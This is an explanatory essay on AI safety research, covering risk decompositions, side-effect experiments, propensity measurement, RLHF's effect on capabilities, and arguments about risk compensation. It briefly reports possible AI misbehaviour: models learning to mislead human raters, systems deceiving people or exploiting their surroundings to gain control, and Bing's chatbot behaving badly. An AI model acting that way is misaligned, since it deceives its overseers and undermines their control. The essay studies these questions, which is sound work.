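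Generality doesn't measure how difficult a task an agent can solve. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) compares an agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 with one that solves every task up to difficulty 2. Both are infinitely general, but the first is more capable.

This kind of generality is also different from breadth, which is what most people mean by the word. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), for example, uses it for an agent's ability to operate across different roles, contexts and tasks. Burden and Hernández-Orallo admit that their measure does not capture success in very different areas. A chess program that beat every opponent up to a certain rating and lost to everyone above it would be perfectly general on a test made up of chess games.

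Capability and generality are often only weakly related in practice. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared them in 13 sets of results from people, other animals and machines. The correlation was weaker than 0.2 in nine of the sets, including a maze test with 496 people, where it was 0.03. In a test of completing letter sequences, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most humans. They solved some difficult sequences but missed simple ones that followed another kind of pattern. The clearest exception was object recognition, with a correlation of 0.92, but the researchers suspect that the narrow range of difficulties in that experiment produced it.

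### Agent control and risk in a grid world

*Agent control* is how reliable and deliberate an agent's actions are. It does not mean human control over the agent. Burden and Hernández-Orallo measure it with entropy, a standard measure of variability. An agent that always ends up in the same state has an entropy of 0 bits, one that is equally likely to be in either of two states has 1 bit, and one spread evenly over four states has 2 bits. For each environment they take

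$$c = H_{\max} - H$$

where *H* is the entropy of the states that the agent can be expected to visit and *H*<sub>max</sub> is the highest value it could take. Agent control is the average of *c* over the environments in which the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. The evaluator chooses *δ*, the tolerable failure rate, which might be 0.1.

They define all this for a small grid. An agent moves up, down, left or right, one cell at a time, and earns a reward if it reaches a goal cell within a fixed number of steps. Some cells are pits that the agent cannot leave. The agent's *risk* is its probability of falling into a pit, averaged over all environments.

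The difficulty of an environment is 1 minus the chance that an agent moving at random would reach the goal, so the random agent succeeds at difficulty *h* with probability 1 − *h*. If the environments cover every difficulty from 0 to 1, its capability is 0.5, half of the maximum. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe this capability as low, which makes sense only if even slightly skilled agents score well above 0.5. A capability score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator measured difficulty.

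The grid is a toy example that gives the terms exact meanings, and the paper reports no large experiment in it. An agent that solves every grid is capable and general. One that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable. One that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is a specialist, perhaps because its training usually put the goal there.

### How the factors interact

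Outside the grid, Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect risk to rise with capability and generality and to fall with agent control, but they add exceptions.

Very incompetent systems are dangerous because they don't do their jobs, like a hospital alarm that misses a failing heart. Burden and Hernández-Orallo call these dangers known unknowns. As capability grows, it becomes harder to list the states a system may pass through and its possible side effects. Once a system is better at a task than its overseers, they cannot fully predict what it will do, because anyone who could would be just as good at the task. The paper calls this *Vingean uncertainty*. A club player can be confident that a chess engine will win without knowing its next move.

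A more general system takes longer to check, because it can do more things. Burden (2024) later put this in terms of dimensions in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. If evaluators need ten settings for each way a task can vary, a task that varies in three ways needs 1,000 tests and one that varies in six needs a million. But generality in the sense of the curve also makes a system easier to rely on. A hospital that translates only simple leaflets would be safer with the first translation program than with the second, because its staff would know where to stop trusting it. The first program would do worse on the hardest texts, though, and mistakes in those could matter most.

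Burden and Hernández-Orallo are less clear about control, because they use the word in two senses. Agent control is steadiness, which makes a system more predictable. They also write of a system's control over its environment, which is closer to power. A robot that moves crates along the same path every day is very steady but has little power over its environment. More steadiness may reduce risk, whereas more power can take away other agents' freedom, so some safety methods penalise an agent for actions that nobody can undo.

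The factors also affect each other. Control over the environment gives a system new actions, which can raise its capability and widen the range of tasks it can do. A capable and general system might exploit weaknesses in its surroundings to gain more control. Specialising in one kind of problem may use up computing resources that other tasks need. Burden and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the factors are "not entirely orthogonal" and leave the exact relationships open.

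### Does more agent control lower risk?

The paper makes one firm claim about the grid, that an agent with more control has less risk. If an agent's control rises, the entropy of the states it visits must have fallen in the environments where it succeeds. The agent is then less likely to leave the path to the goal, and so less likely to enter a pit.

The problem is that control is averaged only over environments where the agent usually succeeds, while risk is averaged over all environments.

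For example, two agents might have to cross a five-by-five grid from the top-left corner to a goal in the bottom-right, where the shortest routes pass through nine cells. Agent A always walks along the top edge and down the right edge. This takes it to the goal in 70% of environments, but in the other 30% there is a pit in the top-right corner, and A walks into it. Agent B can see the pit and always reaches the goal. It chooses at random between two safe nine-cell routes that share only the start and the goal.

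When A succeeds, it visits nine cells equally often, which gives an entropy of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. B spreads its visits over 16 cells and has an entropy of 3.95 bits. The maximum for 25 cells is 4.64 bits.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Environments where it succeeds | 70% | 100% |
| Agent control | 1.47 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Risk | 30% | 0% |

A has about twice as much control as B, and only A ever falls into a pit. The claim therefore needs the extra assumption that whatever makes an agent steadier where it succeeds does not make it more likely to fall into a pit anywhere, including where it fails. The paper comes close to stating this informally when it says that deliberate action can reduce harm if the system's goals fit our safety standards, but its formal argument omits the condition.

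Even if the assumption holds, the claim covers only a small part of the risk. An agent in a pit cannot reach the goal, so the risk in any environment is at most the agent's failure rate there. If *δ* is 0.1, the risk is at most 10% in each environment that counts towards control, even before anyone makes the agent steadier. All larger risks are in environments that the control measure excludes.

The counterexample undermines one claim but not the division into factors. The paper gives good reason to treat capability as one component of risk. Two equally capable systems can differ in how evenly they succeed across tasks, how steadily they act and what they aim at, so safety is neither capability nor its absence. But capability affects which tasks go wrong, what side effects a system can have and how well people can predict it, so nobody can study safety without considering capability. Of the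 four claims about separability, the paper supports the conceptual one and counts against the causal one.

### Other ways to divide up risk

Capability, generality and control are only a few of the features of AI systems that bear on safety. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had already collected many others in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*. Some are internal, such as whether people can interpret the system's goals. Others concern what the environment can do to the system, such as whether an operator can interrupt it, or what the system can do to the environment, such as whether it has a robotic arm. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not fully considered performance, autonomy and generality, which is roughly the gap that Burden and Hernández-Orallo set out to fill in their 2020 paper.

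Several of the features they list make a system both more useful and more dangerous, so developers who choose them are deciding about capability and safety at once. A system that models people's beliefs and wishes can work with them more safely, but it can also deceive them better. One that keeps learning after its release can adapt to its user, but it can also drift from the behaviour its developers tested. Forbidding such learning would rule out many applications.

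*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes a different three-way split, into autonomy, generality and intelligence, in which risk generally increases when all three are high. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A future self-driving car that drove better than any human would be autonomous and intelligent, but because it would be narrow, the risk of people losing control of AI would be negligible. The car could still injure someone in a crash, so the scheme suits some harms better than others. Autonomy also differs from agent control. The lawn mower works without supervision whether it follows a fixed pattern or moves at random, but it would have high agent control only if it followed the fixed pattern.

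Risk also depends on the kind of AI. In *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2020) distinguish *techniques*, such as neural networks, from *artefacts*, the kinds of system people build with them, such as classifiers or personal assistants. A classifier built from a deep neural network is much harder to interpret than one built from a simple decision tree. People can also misjudge an artefact. The researchers suggest that some self-driving car accidents happened because people treated a driver's aid as an independent driver, a confusion that the name "auto-pilot" encourages.

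They searched about 111,000 documents on AI, including about 11,000 research papers, for words connected with particular techniques, artefacts and safety issues. Interest in the safety of an approach tended to peak about five years after interest in the approach itself. Research on representing knowledge in logical form, for instance, peaked in the mid-1980s, and safety papers focused on it most in the early 1990s. The five-year figure is rough, because only about 1,500 of the research papers mentioned safety and the estimate rests on a few peaks in smoothed curves. The most common safety issue was reliability and robustness, and they suggest this is because it is the issue most directly related to a system's performance. If so, safety researchers focused most on the area where their work was hardest to distinguish from ordinary engineering.

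### Harm that does not lower the score

In the grid world, an agent that falls into a pit also fails its task, so an agent that always succeeded would be perfectly safe. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran experiments in which an agent could do harm and still succeed. They used SafeLife, a set of test environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells survive, grow or die according to fixed rules. The agent has to build patterns in marked places and then reach an exit. The board also contains green patterns, which the agent can destroy without gaining or losing points.

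The side-effect score compares how the board develops after the agent has acted with how it would have developed without the agent. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed no green cells, and a score of 1 means it destroyed them all. The researchers trained agents with two common learning methods, DQN and PPO, and tested each agent in 13,000 episodes. They also tested an agent that acted at random.

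| Agent and training steps | Tasks passed | Board explored | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million | 4% | 7% | 0.23 |
| DQN, 10 million | 10% | 11% | 0.27 |
| DQN, 30 million | 30% | 12% | 0.25 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68% | 21% | 0.32 |
| PPO, 10 million | 68% | 13% | 0.24 |
| PPO, 30 million | 71% | 15% | 0.24 |
| Random | 10% | 35% | 0.69 |

Burden and colleagues conclude that more training made the agents much more capable without a similar gain in safety. That describes DQN well, since its pass rate rose sevenfold while its side effects hardly changed. PPO showed nearly the opposite pattern, as its pass rate rose by three percentage points while its side-effect score fell by a quarter.

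The agent with the lowest side-effect score failed 96% of its tasks. It explored little of the board, so it probably caused few side effects mainly because it did so little. The random agent passed more tasks and did three times as much damage. An agent with low capability can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on how it fails. The agents that explored more also tended to do more damage, which fits the idea that unsteady behaviour is risky. However, the share of the board explored is only a rough measure of entropy.

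In the PPO results, the agent did little damage in episodes where it earned almost no reward, the most at intermediate rewards, and very little where it earned the maximum. Burden and colleagues suggest that agents do the most harm when they only partly know what to do. Easy boards may explain some of the pattern, because an agent that finishes quickly has less time to break things.

A follow-up, *How Sure to Be Safe?*, used this idea to make agents safer. It added a confidence measure to existing agents, and a cautious policy that took over whenever confidence fell below a threshold. This improved the trade-off between performance and safety. The method needs a good estimate of when an agent is likely to fail, so it too depends on a kind of capability.

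### From one score to a profile

After their 2020 paper, Burden and Hernández-Orallo both went on to work on how to measure AI systems in general. Burden separates *performance-oriented* evaluation, which reports a score on a particular test, from *capability-oriented* evaluation, which tries to find the abilities behind the score. A score of 80% could mean that a system is good or that the test was easy. He considers good evaluation necessary for safety but not sufficient, because finding a fault doesn't fix it.

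*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which Burden and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote, applies this to language models. The team wrote 18 scales for the demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and had a language model rate 16,108 test questions on each. A tested model then gets 18 characteristic curves instead of one score. One small model, for example, scored 90.5% on one mathematics test and 13.3% on another. Its curve for quantitative reasoning put its ability at about 4.5, while typical questions needed about 2 on the first test and between 4 and 5 on the second, which explains the gap.

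Those scales measure what a model can do, not harm. To measure harm, Hernández-Orallo's group has turned to *propensities*, meaning what a system tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) that more capability normally helps with a task, whereas both too much and too little of a propensity can hurt. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless system takes the third and an overcautious one takes the first.

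They model the chance of success as

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where *θ* is the system's propensity and *l* and *u* are the limits of the acceptable band. The number *a* sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. For the money question the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With their standard settings, a system at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time and one at 3 only about 4%. If *u* becomes infinite, too much is never a problem, and the formula turns into the usual one for capability.

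To keep capability out of the measurement, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote questions so easy that any failure should come from the propensity being tested. When they prompted six families of language models to be more or less risk-averse, for example, they could measure the shift. Propensities and capabilities together predicted results on new tasks better than either did alone, but the gain depended on the task. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* that it appeared for the tendency to answer without knowing, on tests where half the questions could not be answered from the text supplied. For many other tasks, a given propensity makes no difference.

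Romero and colleagues extend the method to 28 propensities, including need for power, altruism and Machiavellianism. They prefer "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded. One language model wrote 8,376 questions, each meant to have a particular acceptable band, and a second model estimated each band without being shown the intended one. The second model's estimate matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%. This tests the questions, and no AI system has yet been scored on them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems' cognitive abilities, also treats propensities as important for safety but leaves a full account of them to others.

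The results so far suggest that evaluators can partly separate what a system can do from what it tends to do, but neither is a measure of safety. In the 2026 experiments on propensities, "success" still meant giving the right answer, and a tendency that lowers a system's test score may be harmless in use, or the reverse. Europa Press' *El futuro de la IA* reports that an August 2026 article in *Science*, led by Hernández-Orallo, proposes judging AI by its overall benefits and harms to society instead of by how well it matches human values. Evaluators would simulate scenarios before a system's release and ask whether society would be better off with it.

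## Does research done for safety also speed up capabilities?

Even if evaluators can distinguish what a system is able to do from what it tends to do, research that improves one may also improve the other. Safety research can advance capabilities directly, by making models more capable or useful, or indirectly, when making a system safer leads people to build or release a more powerful one.

The main direct example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Safety researchers developed it, and it later helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

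### How RLHF works

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. This works well in video games, which keep score, but most everyday tasks have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer could write a reward based on the robot's sensors, but the robot might collect it without making anything a person would eat. The paper, written by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, links this problem to worries about misalignment, including Bostrom's.

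Their solution is to learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns from these choices. The program trains to collect as much predicted reward as it can, the person compares new clips, and the cycle continues. If the predicted rewards in the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predictor assumes that a person will prefer the first clip with probability

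$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

For example, totals of 2 and 1 give 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip anyway, training raises *R*₂ relative to *R*₁ until the predictions fit the choices.

With about an hour of such feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody knew how to write a good reward. People had to judge less than 1% of the program's behaviour, which made the method practical for the best systems of the time.

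Christiano and colleagues expected from the start that the work would benefit capabilities, and gave this as a second reason for doing it. Hard-to-specify goals limited where people could use reinforcement learning, and the researchers wrote that overcoming this could "increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

### What RLHF did to language models

OpenAI's GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is a different task from helping a user. Someone who asked it what to pack for a week in Oslo might get three more questions like the ones people post on travel forums.

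OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF to fix this. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. This took 33,000 prompts.
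3. The language model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores from the reward model, on 31,000 prompts.

They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When InstructGPT also had 175 billion, contractors preferred its answers 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when its prompt included examples of good answers, but contractors still preferred the larger InstructGPT model 71% of the time.

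The new models were also safer in some respects. They made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks where the answer should only use information from the prompt, such as summarising. They also produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked them to be respectful, but they were no better on two tests of social bias.

Whether this counts as an advance in capabilities depends on the measure. Scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, fell after RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the third step. RLHF therefore did not raise general capabilities as those tests measure them. But the models became much better at the tasks customers gave them, which is capability in the ordinary sense, since customers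 have little use for knowledge that a model doesn't apply to their questions.

The contractors' preferences are an imperfect measure, since contractors had also supplied training data, but a separate group who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often. The result also mattered commercially, because a model less than a hundredth of the size is much cheaper to run. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers, so the team had in effect trained the models for the company's market. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with RLHF, and RLHF became a standard part of making a chatbot.

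### Did RLHF hasten the race?

After ChatGPT's success, Paul Christiano, who had led much of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in an online post, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers would struggle to make progress on harder alignment problems before they had put a basic solution into practice. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components as RLHF. A working version of RLHF also lets researchers see how it fails, for instance when a model learns to mislead the people who rate it.

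Christiano thought RLHF had done little to speed up capabilities. It was "just not that important to the bottom line", because imitating good answers worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF anyway once it became profitable. He thought avoiding it might even have backfired, because people would have gone on underestimating what AI could do, and progress would have been more abrupt once they found out. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

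A critic who replied to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic also argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and had an effect comparable to investing another $10 billion in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved, that ChatGPT was easier to use, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were.

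The critic guessed total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. The critic gave RLHF at least half of the credit for ChatGPT's impact, so its share would be at least four to eight weeks. All these figures are guesses. Another commenter thought the investment total was far too high, which would make $10 billion a larger share of it.

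The two sides agreed that ChatGPT had sped up AI but disagreed about how much of this was due to RLHF, and mainly about whether imitation would have done as well. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If that was right, RLHF had great commercial value, because companies need chatbots that behave well even when users try to provoke them. Such behavior is also a safety property, and the part of RLHF that made chatbots less abusive probably also helped them sell.

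If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, safety researchers only brought forward its benefits and harms, so RLHF also deserves less credit for safety. His defence then depends on whether the extra years of studying RLHF helped safety more than the extra weeks of capabilities progress hurt it. The extra years plausibly helped more if researchers used them well, but his post gives no way to measure this.

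### A case from interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, often to check whether a system is safe. Researchers at Anthropic found that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, contain parts they called *induction heads*. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it then will come next.

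Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned this ability into a test in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They wanted to build a faster alternative to the transformer using state space models, which handled long texts efficiently but were worse than transformers at language. In their induction head test, the model reads a string of letters in which a special marker is followed by, for example, an *f*. When the marker appears again at the end, the model has to answer *f*. In their associative recall test, the model has to remember several such pairs.

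| Model with two layers | Induction head test | Associative recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5% | 25% |
| Gated State Spaces | 7% | 78% |
| S4D | 36% | 86% |
| H3, the new design | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attention, as in transformers | 100% | 100% |

Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass both tests and report that what they learned from the tests also improved its performance on real language. A year later, *Zoology* (2023), a paper on recall in efficient language models, cited both H3 and Anthropic's study of induction heads.

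This is good evidence that an idea from interpretability was useful to people improving capabilities. It is hard to say how useful, because the older models also fell short on the associative recall test, so Fu and colleagues might have found the weakness with that test alone.

### A rule for judging safety research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call an unintended gain in general capabilities from safety research a *capabilities externality*. Like Dafoe, they think added capability can make a system safer or more dangerous, so they do not consider such gains bad in themselves. But they argue that a safety researcher who wants to be sure of helping should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, not just a safety score, because many other people are already working on capabilities.

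They recommend measuring a method's effect on both safety and capabilities. For example, a researcher with a new method for spotting unusual images should report how much better it spots them and whether it also makes the model more accurate at ordinary classification. These gains should be compared with what would have happened by default. Suppose that, in ordinary image models, each extra point of accuracy comes with 1.5 extra points on the test for unusual images. A method that adds 3 points on that test improves the balance between safety and capabilities if accuracy stays the same, but not if accuracy also rises by 2 points, because any other 2-point gain in accuracy would have added the same 3 points.

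This is a way to pursue *differential progress*, or advancing safety faster than capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika also offer a stricter rule for cautious researchers, which is to avoid capabilities externalities altogether. A method that greatly improved safety and slightly improved general capabilities would satisfy the basic rule but not the stricter one.

Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a likely source of capabilities externalities, meaning that it speeds up capabilities as a side effect. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model on users' preferences may amount to making it smarter. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather teach models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge. They also divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident,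 and an honest one asserts only what it believes. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

### The checklist applied to adversarial training

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned the rule into a questionnaire for researchers. Six of its 15 questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. They filled it in for several existing methods, including *adversarial training*, which makes image classifiers harder to fool. During training, an algorithm makes small changes to each image, chosen to mislead the classifier as much as possible, and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly.

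| Question, in short | Their answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|
| How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | It makes models more secure, but less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train |
| How might it speed up capabilities or catastrophic risks? | Other researchers have used adversarial training to improve language models |
| Does it advance the usual tasks of capabilities research? | No |
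| Does it help with general goals, such as prediction, planning, efficiency or following instructions? | No |
| In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict this skill? | No |
| Does it advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? | No |

Adversarial training does well on the checklist. RLHF would do badly, because Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to follow clear instructions and be helpful, and both are on the list of general goals. Yet the measurements that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend could lead to the opposite conclusion, because RLHF slightly lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard tests. The checklist seems closer to the truth here, since a researcher who looked only at standard tests would have missed the effect that made RLHF commercially important.

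### Problems with the rule

Capabilities externalities are hard to foresee. A researcher usually fills in the checklist when a paper is finished, but other people may find new uses for the work years later. Adversarial training had already been used to improve language models, but Hendrycks and Mazeika still answered no to the question about general goals because that use was not part of the original paper. They also thought there was little more to gain from it. Anthropic's work on induction heads could have passed the checklist when it came out, before anyone had used the idea to design H3.

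Safety research can speed up capabilities through its tools as well as its ideas. Jiminy Cricket is a set of text adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. In their assessment of it, Hendrycks and Mazeika noted that its developers had sped up a popular software library to run their experiments. The faster library helped capabilities research a little, though similar tools already existed.

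Some useful safety work also fails the test. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, and a medical chatbot that stops inventing doses could save lives, even if the only change is better medical knowledge. Hendrycks and Mazeika could reply that companies will do this work anyway because customers want it, so safety researchers should spend their time on something else. That is a good reply when customers can see the problem, but a weaker one when only a specialist would notice that a chatbot's advice is slightly wrong. It also doesn't address Christiano's argument that a method with large externalities may be the first step towards one that solves a harder problem.

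The rule can also favour a method because it lowers capabilities, but the method won't make the world safer if competing developers skip it because of its drawbacks. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme example of building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010, which would prevent catastrophes but is unrealistic because developers gain too much from going further. Adversarial training has a milder form of this problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that its drawbacks keep it from being used in most real image classifiers, and their checklist includes a separate question about competitive pressure for this reason.

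The rule is more useful for deciding where to spend scarce research money than for deciding whether a piece of work makes AI safer. A funder who applied it strictly in 2017 would probably have rejected RLHF, and Christiano and his critic disagree about whether that would have been a mistake.

### When safer technology invites more risk

A method can pass the checklist and still lead to more dangerous AI if people respond to it by taking more risk. This is *risk compensation*, as when a driver with better brakes goes faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory to work out when risk compensation would outweigh the benefits of safer technology. In its model, two states compete to deploy a powerful technology, as in the race models that followed Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, but a state can also wait until it understands the technology better.

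Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, and in each period it may move up a level. It can do nothing, deploy the most powerful version that its knowledge allows, or deploy a weaker version if there is one. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −*e* if it loses, where *e* is the enmity between the states. Because *e* is less than 1, both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

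In one of their examples, one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and *e* is 0.3. Each use of the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster. Stafford and colleagues vary the risk of the most powerful version and look for the least dangerous equilibrium. With the values they use for everything else, their equations give these results:

| Risk per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
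|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most powerful version at once | 17% |

Safety research that cut the risk from 22% to 16% would make each use of the technology safer, but it would make a disaster more than four times as likely because the danger would no longer keep both states from using the most powerful version.

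Once both states use their most powerful version, further safety research can only help. Cutting the risk from 16% to 10% reduces the chance of disaster from 17% to about 11%. Similarly, bitter rivals are willing to deploy very dangerous technology, so they have less caution for safety research to undo, and the research is more likely to reduce the overall risk. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire between states on fairly good terms.

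Stafford and colleagues prove that this effect occurs between two states with equal knowledge, provided that the weaker version is moderately effective and its risk is low enough. Otherwise the weaker version is a poor alternative, and the states have less reason to hold back. Their calculations show the same pattern when one state is ahead.

The example changes only the risk of the most powerful version. Real safety research might make the weaker version safer too, which would do more good. The model also assumes that both states know the risks exactly. If they underestimate the danger, they are probably deploying the most powerful version already, and research that makes it safer would help.

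Stafford and colleagues do not conclude that safety research is harmful in general, but they suggest that researchers should sometimes withhold small safety advances until they have a large one, or work on making a less powerful version of a technology safer so that states choose it instead. One of their examples is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have held back from using partly for fear of terrible mistakes. A modest improvement in safety might be enough to change that. Their advice is hard to follow because a researcher would have to know how cautious governments are and how much safer the technology must become. If the researcher guesses wrong, people may die in accidents that a published result would have prevented.

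### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) make a more sweeping argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder to refuse. They suggest that some AI safety measures may be like the chalk, because they let AI become more powerful before it fails.

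The argument has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will certainly happen. Cappelen and his colleagues suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures increase the power that we expect AI to have when it first fails.
- We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

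Together, these premises imply that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to give up. They don't apply the argument to all safety work. Sterilising a scalpel, for example, does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an AI system would fail this year and do 1 unit of harm. A safety measure prevents this, but next year the system is more powerful and would do 3 units of harm if it failed, which happens with probability *p*. The expected harm with the measure is 3*p*, so the measure reduces expected harm if *p* is less than one third. If next year's failure is certain (*p* = 1), the measure triples the harm.

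One reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call *Optimism*, is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. They give three reasons for doubt:

- Safety measures depend on fallible people, rules and equipment, which limits how reliable they can be.
- Near-perfect safety requires precision, whereas damage does not.
- Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

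These are good reasons to think that perfect safety is unattainable, but in the example *p* only has to be below one third. Cappelen and colleagues must also assume that the possible harm keeps growing. If next year's failure would do 300 units of harm, *p* would have to be below 1 in 300. The possible harm may keep growing for AI that people expect to become far more powerful than humans, but the argument does not establish this.

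Another reply is *Mitigation*, which means reducing the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues expect the same three problems to limit mitigation too. They allow that some measures both prevent failures and make them less harmful, like handles on a rock face that make climbing easier and give a falling climber something to grab. Such handles could be a great idea even if they lead her to climb higher.

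Cappelen and colleagues discuss a reply they call *Holism*, which is that the first failure is not the only one that matters. Suppose that after this year's failure people would repair the system and carry on as before. The expected harm is then 1 + 3*p* without the safety measure and 3*p* with it, so the measure helps whatever *p* is. The argument against safety measures works only if an early failure stops AI development, slows it down or makes people more careful. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved. They agree that it would be right to save the village, but reply that with AI the later disasters are less certain, and that a small disaster might make people take precautions against a larger one. That is possible, but the case against safety measures then depends on a guess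 about how people react to disasters.

The argument also applies only to measures that let developers go further. A reader of *AI safety* on the forum LessWrong objected that the main safety proposal is to pause or stop AI development. The example of the climber fits that proposal badly, because a pause would be more like persuading her to come down. Another reader accepted that the criticism applied to their own alignment methods, but added that developers seemed to be rushing ahead even without a promising method. If so, the third premise is doubtful too, because a climber who would keep climbing without chalk gains little height from having it.

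## Does safety research need more capable models?

A pause in AI development would give safety researchers more time, but it would also deny them stronger models to study. Whether a pause would help them overall depends on how much of their work requires *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. Leading AI companies argue that much of it does. Critics reply that researchers have years of work to do on existing models.

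Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that a stronger model can help in two ways, because researchers can study it and can also use it to do research. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of thinking.) The evidence on these two uses is quite different.

### The companies' case

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic called the need to do safety research on frontier models a major reason for its existence. Its argument starts from a general view of science, that researchers make progress by testing ideas against the thing they are studying. Someone who only theorises about AI may spend years on problems that never arise and miss the ones that do. Anthropic accepted that this alone doesn't require large models, since people could experiment on small ones. It gave four reasons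 why small ones are not enough:

- Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. Examples are debate between AI systems and Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to judge answers against written principles.
- Researchers worry mostly about future models, so they need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
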